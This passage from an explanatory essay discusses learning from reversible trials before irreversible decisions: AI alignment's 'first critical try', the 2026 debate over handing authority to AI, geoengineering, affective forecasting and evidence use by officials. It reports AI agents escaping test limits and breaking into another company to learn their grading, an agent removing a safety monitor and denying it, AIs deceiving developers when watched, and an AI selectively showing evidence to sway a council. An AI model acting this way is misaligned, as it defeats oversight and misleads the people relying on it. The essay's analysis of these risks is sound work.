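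Yudkowsky grants that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and thinks they would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. But he questions whether the lessons would apply to stronger systems. A more capable AI has options that a weaker one lacked, so new faults can appear, and faults that developers thought they had fixed can return. For instance, an AI that can deceive its developers may behave well only because they are watching. Developers could try to provoke such faults early, in a laboratory, but they would first have to foresee all the dangerous ones.

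Critics reply that the early tries are more useful than this. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, such as catching an AI trying to seize power. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several such replies, including Sam Marks's suggestion that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. If ability grows gradually, developers will have worked on many generations of AI before one becomes dangerous, and will have learned something from each about the next.

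Carlsmith also questions whether a critical try has to happen. He ties it to the moment when AIs could disempower all humans if they tried, and distinguishes cases in which a single AI could do so from other cases. Developers might at least be able to prevent any single AI from reaching that position.

The disagreement is about how much the dangerous generation resembles the ones before it. By the same arithmetic as for Kalai's simulated worlds, twenty generations without a serious failure would rule out only risks above about 14% per generation (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05), and they would rule out less if the next generation is different in kind. Apollo Research similarly writes in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that tests on present models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written for colleagues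 at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about later ones.

Events in 2026 partly supported both sides. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Nobody died, and developers now have a failure they can study in detail, as critics of the first-critical-try argument expected. But learning by stages works only if people notice what went wrong at one stage before they start the next, and here the lesson came late. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, and the company gave a partial public account only at the end of July.

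### The dispute of November 2026

That autumn, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up such power. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once an AI has been shown to prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping the decisions in human hands is irrational and perhaps unethical. They draw a comparison with self-driving cars, which they think should be allowed to take over the driving once statistics show that they are safer.

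Mills cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Mills also cited Amodei's view that people will often want to stay in charge even when they make worse decisions than AI would. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had already described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over from people. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that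 people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

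Outside commentators disagree about the exchange. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Axios account uncharitable and Amodei's reply consistent with earlier statements. But he thinks no AI company has a sound plan for avoiding a handover if it builds superintelligence. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

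The comparison with cars works for decisions that resemble driving. Cars make millions of separate trips, crashes are noticed immediately, and a city that dislikes the cars can ban them. Governing a society has none of these features, so good statistics on driving are weak evidence about governing. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government therefore roughly separates what people can try out first from what they can't.

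But a series of successful trials can lead to an arrangement that nobody has tried. Suppose the council hands an AI the timetables, then the hiring, then the budget, each after a successful one-year trial. Because each trial adds only one task while people still do the rest, none tests the final arrangement, in which nobody on the staff could do any of these tasks. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something similar on a larger scale, where people can no longer understand the finance and politics that govern their lives.

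### What is left when there is no pilot

Past events are the easiest substitute to obtain, and they show effects at full scale. The eruption of Pinatubo confirmed that a sulphur haze cools the planet, and Robock's *Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* uses evidence from volcanoes to identify risks of ozone loss and changes in rainfall. But as the monsoon figures show, a past event can differ from the real decision in ways that change the answer. The analogues for a handover to AI are even less close. Elected governments have given independent central banks control of interest rates, mostly with good results, but those governments can take back control by changing the law. Supporters of handover can cite central banks and opponents can cite dictators, and nobody can test which example is the better guide.

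Component tests, which examine one part of a plan, are usually cheap and are more useful for ruling a plan out than for approving it. If SCoPEx had found a sudden fall in ozone, Geoengineering Monitor thinks this would probably have ended the whole idea, whereas a good result would have left the monsoon question open. Developers can likewise test whether an AI admits its mistakes or accepts being switched off. Failing such a test is a strong reason to keep power from the AI, but passing is much weaker evidence of how it would act once nobody could switch it off.

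A reversible first step gives evidence from the real system, as long as people can actually go back. Geoengineering becomes harder to reverse as it grows. In simulations, stopping a large scheme makes the planet warm much faster than if nobody had started it. By then, an industry with many jobs would also be lobbying to continue. The council could preserve its own ability to go back by having its staff run the budget instead of the AI for one month every year. It would have to pay staff it seldom uses, and they would probably make some worse decisions, but it would find out each year whether it could still manage without the AI.

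Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose an irreversible measure is worth +100 if it works and −200 if it doesn't, and ten years of research would reveal which. Waiting reduces the benefit of a working measure from 100 to 70. With a 60% chance of success, acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42, because the decision maker can drop the measure if the research shows it doesn't work. Waiting is better unless the chance of success exceeds about 87%. If the research would reveal nothing, waiting only reduces the benefit. Delay may also fail because somebody else acts first, as Lazard's account of geoengineering suggests.

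Finally, different regions can take different paths. This is impossible for the climate, but countries could give AI different amounts of authority and compare the results after some years. If one fails, the others can still help it or avoid its mistake. The comparison would provide only weak evidence, however. With one bold region that gives AI more authority and one cautious region that gives it less, the bold one would come out ahead half the time by chance alone. With three of each, all three bold regions would come out ahead of all three cautious ones by chance only one time in twenty, but that figure assumes random assignment, and countries will choose their own paths. The cautious regions may have to accept slower growth for decades, and may give up before the results are in. The arrangement also protects them only while the regions stay separate. If an AI with full authority in one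 region became able to overpower the rest, the cautious regions could no longer follow their own path, and the comparison would end.

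## Do people revise their goals when shown the likely consequences?

Suppose that before the first school converts, the council gets a trustworthy prediction that, because of the reform, former pupils will earn 1,000 a year more at 25 and many will have left for the capital. The councillors still have to judge whether they would be glad of that result, and act accordingly.

### Predicting one's own reaction

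An affective forecast is a prediction of one's own future feelings. People usually know which of two events they will enjoy more. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that they often overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, an error psychologists call the impact bias. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, academics waiting to hear about a permanent post expected that a refusal would make them much less happy for years. Among academics who had been through the decision some years earlier, those who had been refused were about as happy as those who had got the post.

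Wilson and Gilbert give two causes. People concentrate on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives. They also don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of bad news and stop dwelling on it. A councillor who imagines the half-emptied town might therefore reject the plan because of a loss the town would get over.

People also underestimate their future feelings. Wilson and Gilbert note that shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Similarly, a councillor whose grown-up children live nearby may underestimate how much other parents miss theirs. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* adds that intense feelings tend to fade faster than mild ones. If so, a school bus that is always late could bother residents for longer than a school closure.

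Critics think much of the bias comes from how researchers word their questions. In *Accuracy and artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suggest that people misread the forecasting question. Suppose a researcher asks voters how happy they will be a month after their party loses. Some will instead say how they expect to feel about the defeat. A month later, the researcher asks how happy they are in general. By then they are thinking about other things, so their forecast looks far too gloomy. Levine and colleagues argue that people can accurately predict how strongly they will feel about the event itself.

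Wilson and Gilbert answered in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's team had left out contrary studies and miscoded others. Levine's team replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after the exclusions and recoding Wilson and Gilbert wanted. The two sides disagree mainly about how strong feelings are at first, since Levine's team accepts that people may overestimate how long feelings last.

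The critics' distinction is useful to the council even if they are wrong about the size of the bias. How cheerful residents are in year 19 will depend on many things besides the town's schools. The council needs to know what residents will think of the reform's results, which is closer to the question the critics believe people can answer.

### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul goes further in *Transformative Experience* (2014), arguing that people have no way of making some of these forecasts at all. The argument is about choices such as whether to have a first child:

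1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person gives each possible outcome a value and weighs it by its probability.
2. The value of becoming a parent depends largely on what being a parent is like.
3. Nobody can know what it will be like for them until they have done it.
4. So a person who has no children can't give the outcome a value, and can't make the choice in the usual way.

Facts about sleep and nursery fees don't fill the gap in step 3. Parenthood also changes what people care about, so even if someone could foresee being satisfied as a parent, that satisfaction would belong to a person with different priorities. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether one wants to discover what such a life is like and who one would become.

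Elizabeth Harman and other philosophers have replied that people can rely on the testimony of those who have had the experience. Testimony can work better than imagination. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. They were more accurate when they knew how another woman had rated the same man than when they had his photograph and profile, although most expected the profile to help more. The Happier Lives Institute likewise recommends measuring how people feel about their lives rather than relying on intuition.

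Paul answers that such reports describe how things went for other people. If 80% of parents are glad they had children, a particular person still doesn't know whether they would be among the 80%, and choosing based on that figure alone would mean setting aside their own view of what matters. Parents who are glad they had children also judge the choice by values they acquired by becoming parents.

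Paul's first point is less of a problem for a council than for a couple. The council is choosing for thousands of people, so the share who will be glad is much of what it needs to know. But nobody has yet lived with the results of a new plan. The council could ask people in towns that lost their young adults for other reasons, such as a mine closing, what they miss. It could also have a language model write the memoirs of a 25-year-old who went through the reformed schools, but these would be invented, even if they were very convincing.

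### When the outcome changes the judges

People's approval of a policy can change a great deal once they have lived with it. Shortly before Stockholm tried a congestion charge in 2006, about a third of residents supported it. After the seven-month trial, in which traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth, just over half voted to keep it, and by 2011 support had reached about 70%. Some residents had learned that the charge worked, while others may have got used to it or come to care more about quiet streets than about driving for free.

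If only the earlier opinion counts, a later change of mind can't affect the decision, and Stockholm would have dropped a measure that most of its people came to like. But a planner who counts only the later opinion can succeed by making people content with whatever they get, because people adjust their wishes to what is available. The residents of a town without young adults, for example, may stop wanting what young adults bring and say in a survey that they are perfectly happy.

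It seems more sensible to ask how people's opinions changed than to automatically favour the earlier or later opinion. Later approval deserves more weight if people know the alternative, if they could easily have turned against the measure, and if nobody designed the experience to win them over. Stockholm meets these conditions fairly well, because the city switched the charge off before the vote, so residents had recently lived both with and without it. The school reform meets them poorly, because each 25-year-old will have had only one schooling, which will have shaped the standards they judge it by.

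The council could adopt only plans that people would approve of both beforehand and afterwards. That protects against the worst mistakes, but it would have ruled out the congestion charge.

### What officials do with evidence

Even councillors who judge the result correctly may not act on it. The most encouraging evidence comes from two experiments with local politicians in Brazil, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then give up lottery tickets to learn the result of a real trial. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and those who learned the result moved their estimates towards it. They gave more weight to larger trials. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

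The other experiment measured what mayors from 1,818 municipalities did after a convention they all attended. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points.

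Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended the session. If the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, it raised the use of letters by just under four percentage points across everyone invited. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the session may have worked by reminding mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, or that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The letters were also an especially easy policy to adopt, since they were cheap and simple.

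American cities did less with evidence from their own trials. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 of them ran 73 nudge trials with one of the two government teams whose results were much smaller than the published ones. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos later asked every department involved whether it was using the version it had tested, and found that it was in 27% of cases (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2024).

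| Trials | Share the city adopted |
|---|---|
| The nudge seemed to make things worse | 25% |
| It seemed to help, but not significantly | 25% |
| It helped significantly | 30% |
| The city already sent a similar letter or email | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The city had sent nothing similar before | 12% (6 of 52) |

So whether a city adopted a nudge depended mainly on whether it already had a routine for sending the letter, and hardly at all on whether the nudge had worked. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern within individual cities, and for online messages that cost almost nothing to send, so it can't be explained by some cities being better run or by the cost of postage. They attribute it to inertia. After a trial with a new letter, cities usually didn't send any letter again. Adopting every nudge that worked would have improved the outcomes the cities were targeting by an average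 of 2.70 percentage points, but the actual gain was about 0.89 points.

The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful nudges. A key answer was for decision makers to treat the matter as a priority, while stronger evidence ranked near the bottom. This weakens the hope that better simulations will lead to better decisions. It also suggests which corrections to a school reform are likely to happen. The city already carries out conversions every year, so evidence for changing the next batch may well have an effect. Evidence for doing something quite different is less likely to, because the city has no existing routine for acting on it.

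### Changing the plan and changing the goal

The mayors' goal was the same before and after the session: they wanted people to pay their taxes. They had learned about a better way to achieve it. A council that switches timetables may also have only found a better way to reach the same goal, or it may have decided that its goal was wrong.

Suppose a councillor scores each plan as

gain in yearly earnings at 25 − *w* × extra former pupils per hundred who leave,

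where *w* is how much of that gain the councillor would give up to keep one more in a hundred. The AI's plan adds 1,000 to earnings, and a milder plan adds 400 and makes nobody leave. One councillor has a *w* of 50 and believes that the AI's plan will drive away five in a hundred. The AI's plan then scores 750 and wins. When a simulation shows that 20 will leave, its score falls to 0 and the councillor switches to the milder plan. The goal hasn't changed, because *w* is still 50.

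A second councillor knows from the start that 20 will leave, but has a *w* of only 10, so the AI's plan scores 800. After seeing a film of the half-emptied town, this councillor raises *w* to 50 and switches too. Both now vote the same way, but only the second has revised the goal, or perhaps discovered a preference that was already there, as the family did with its kitchen. To tell these two kinds of change apart, someone has to ask the councillors about the trade-off before and after they see the prediction. A conditional market can't distinguish them, because it treats the goal as fixed.

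Direct evidence that people revise their goals in this way is scarce. The shoppers who lowered their ratings of the chatbot once they knew the result still wanted the same television. Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, come closer. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, spends a weekend reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the survey again. Opinions often change substantially. At the first deliberative poll, in Manchester in 1994, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. But the participants presumably wanted less crime throughout, so they changed their minds about the means rather than the goal.

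In eight polls that Texan electricity companies held between 1996 and 1998, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average. That looks more like a change of priorities, although some customers may just have learned that the extra cost was smaller than they had feared. The organisers did not, in either case, show people a prediction of life under a policy and ask whether they still wanted what they had asked for.

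### A developer restates its aims

AI companies sometimes publicly revise the goals they set for their models. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision would be a good example of a company learning from results if OpenAI had made it after studying the effects of its earlier instructions.

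The public record doesn't show that evidence about likely consequences led OpenAI to revise its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models get smarter and take more consequential actions, the company wants them to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions no incident or study of outcomes behind the revision. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the two events together but doesn't say that one caused the other, and a document of that length probably took more than a week to revise.

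The aims also may not have changed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute prohibitions did not change. But some changes look like changes of aim. The principle that the model should control its side effects used to be one of OpenAI's fixed rules, and users can now explicitly override it. OpenAI also cut back passages that asked the model to love humanity and be curious. It described the removed text as style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

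OpenAI's own goal seems to have stayed the same. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. On this view, the Spec is a means to that goal. The company says its models don't yet fully follow the new version and that it will keep revising both the models and the Spec as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback.

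### Simulating years of reflection

If people can't judge an outcome until they have lived with it and thought it over, an AI could try to simulate that experience and reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes the most ambitious version of this. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act on the wishes that most of these improved people shared.

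Yudkowsky recognised that such predictions could fail in several ways. The AI might be unable to tell which of several conclusions a person would reach. The person's wishes might contradict each other even after reflection. Or the conclusion might differ so much from the person's present views that no explanation would make it acceptable to them now. This last case is the hardest for a principal, who would have to trust a conclusion they can't recognise as their own.

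One objection is value drift. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that somebody could approve of each small step of reflection and still arrive at values that would have horrified them at the start. Suppose a simulated councillor keeps 98% of their moral judgements in each round of reflection and never returns to one they have dropped. After a hundred rounds, about 13% of the original judgements remain. Real moral progress could produce the same figure, so the amount of change doesn't show whether the councillor has grown wiser or merely drifted. Real people also argue with neighbours and see their ideas fail, which may keep them from drifting. A simulation would have to reproduce these influences, but today's language models hardly changed their survey answers even when researchers told them how a pandemic had progressed.

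In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel raised a different difficulty while criticizing the ideal-adviser theory, which says that a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of that person would want for them. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing the others. Someone who has lived only in a closed religious community has an experience that an adviser who remembers life in a big city can't have. The adviser could live each life with the memory of the others erased, then get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubts that this would produce a single settled point of view, and the verdict might depend on which life the adviser remembered last. An adviser with such vast experience might also see an ordinary human life roughly as a healthy person sees severe brain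 damage, and wish for something that the ordinary person would hate.

These objections are strongest if the AI acts on the simulated verdict. They are weaker if the AI only presents the verdict and its reasons, because real people can then judge the reasons for themselves. The new Model Spec takes this more modest approach. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and help them reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email. Similarly, the council's AI could report that most simulated councillors came to regret the reform after ten years, and explain why.

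### Who chooses what the councillors see

No council can look at everything a simulation produces, so somebody has to choose what it sees. The wording alone can also change a decision. In a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72% preferred the certain option when the descriptions gave the number of people saved, but 22% did when they gave the number of deaths, although the outcomes were the same. A council could likewise respond differently to "four in five former pupils have work" than to "one in five has none".

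The choice of which simulated lives to show can mislead even more. Suppose 30% of the simulated 25-year-olds regret their schooling. If the council watches ten of them, drawn by lot, there is only a 3% chance that it will see no regret. An AI that picks the ten itself can make sure the council sees none, and if it also wrote the plan, its training may have given it a reason to. Drawing lots is therefore an easy safeguard, but with only ten random lives, as with a small pilot, the council can easily miss a rare harm. If the reform seriously harms one pupil in twenty, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will be among those harmed.

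Vivid cases have the opposite drawback, because a film of one miserable life may influence the council more than a table recording a hundred contented ones. The council should see both the films and the counts, along with a simulation of the same city under the old timetable. Organisers of deliberative polls have people from opposing sides check the briefing material before participants read it. A council could go further and let the reform's opponents search the simulation and choose some of what the council watches.
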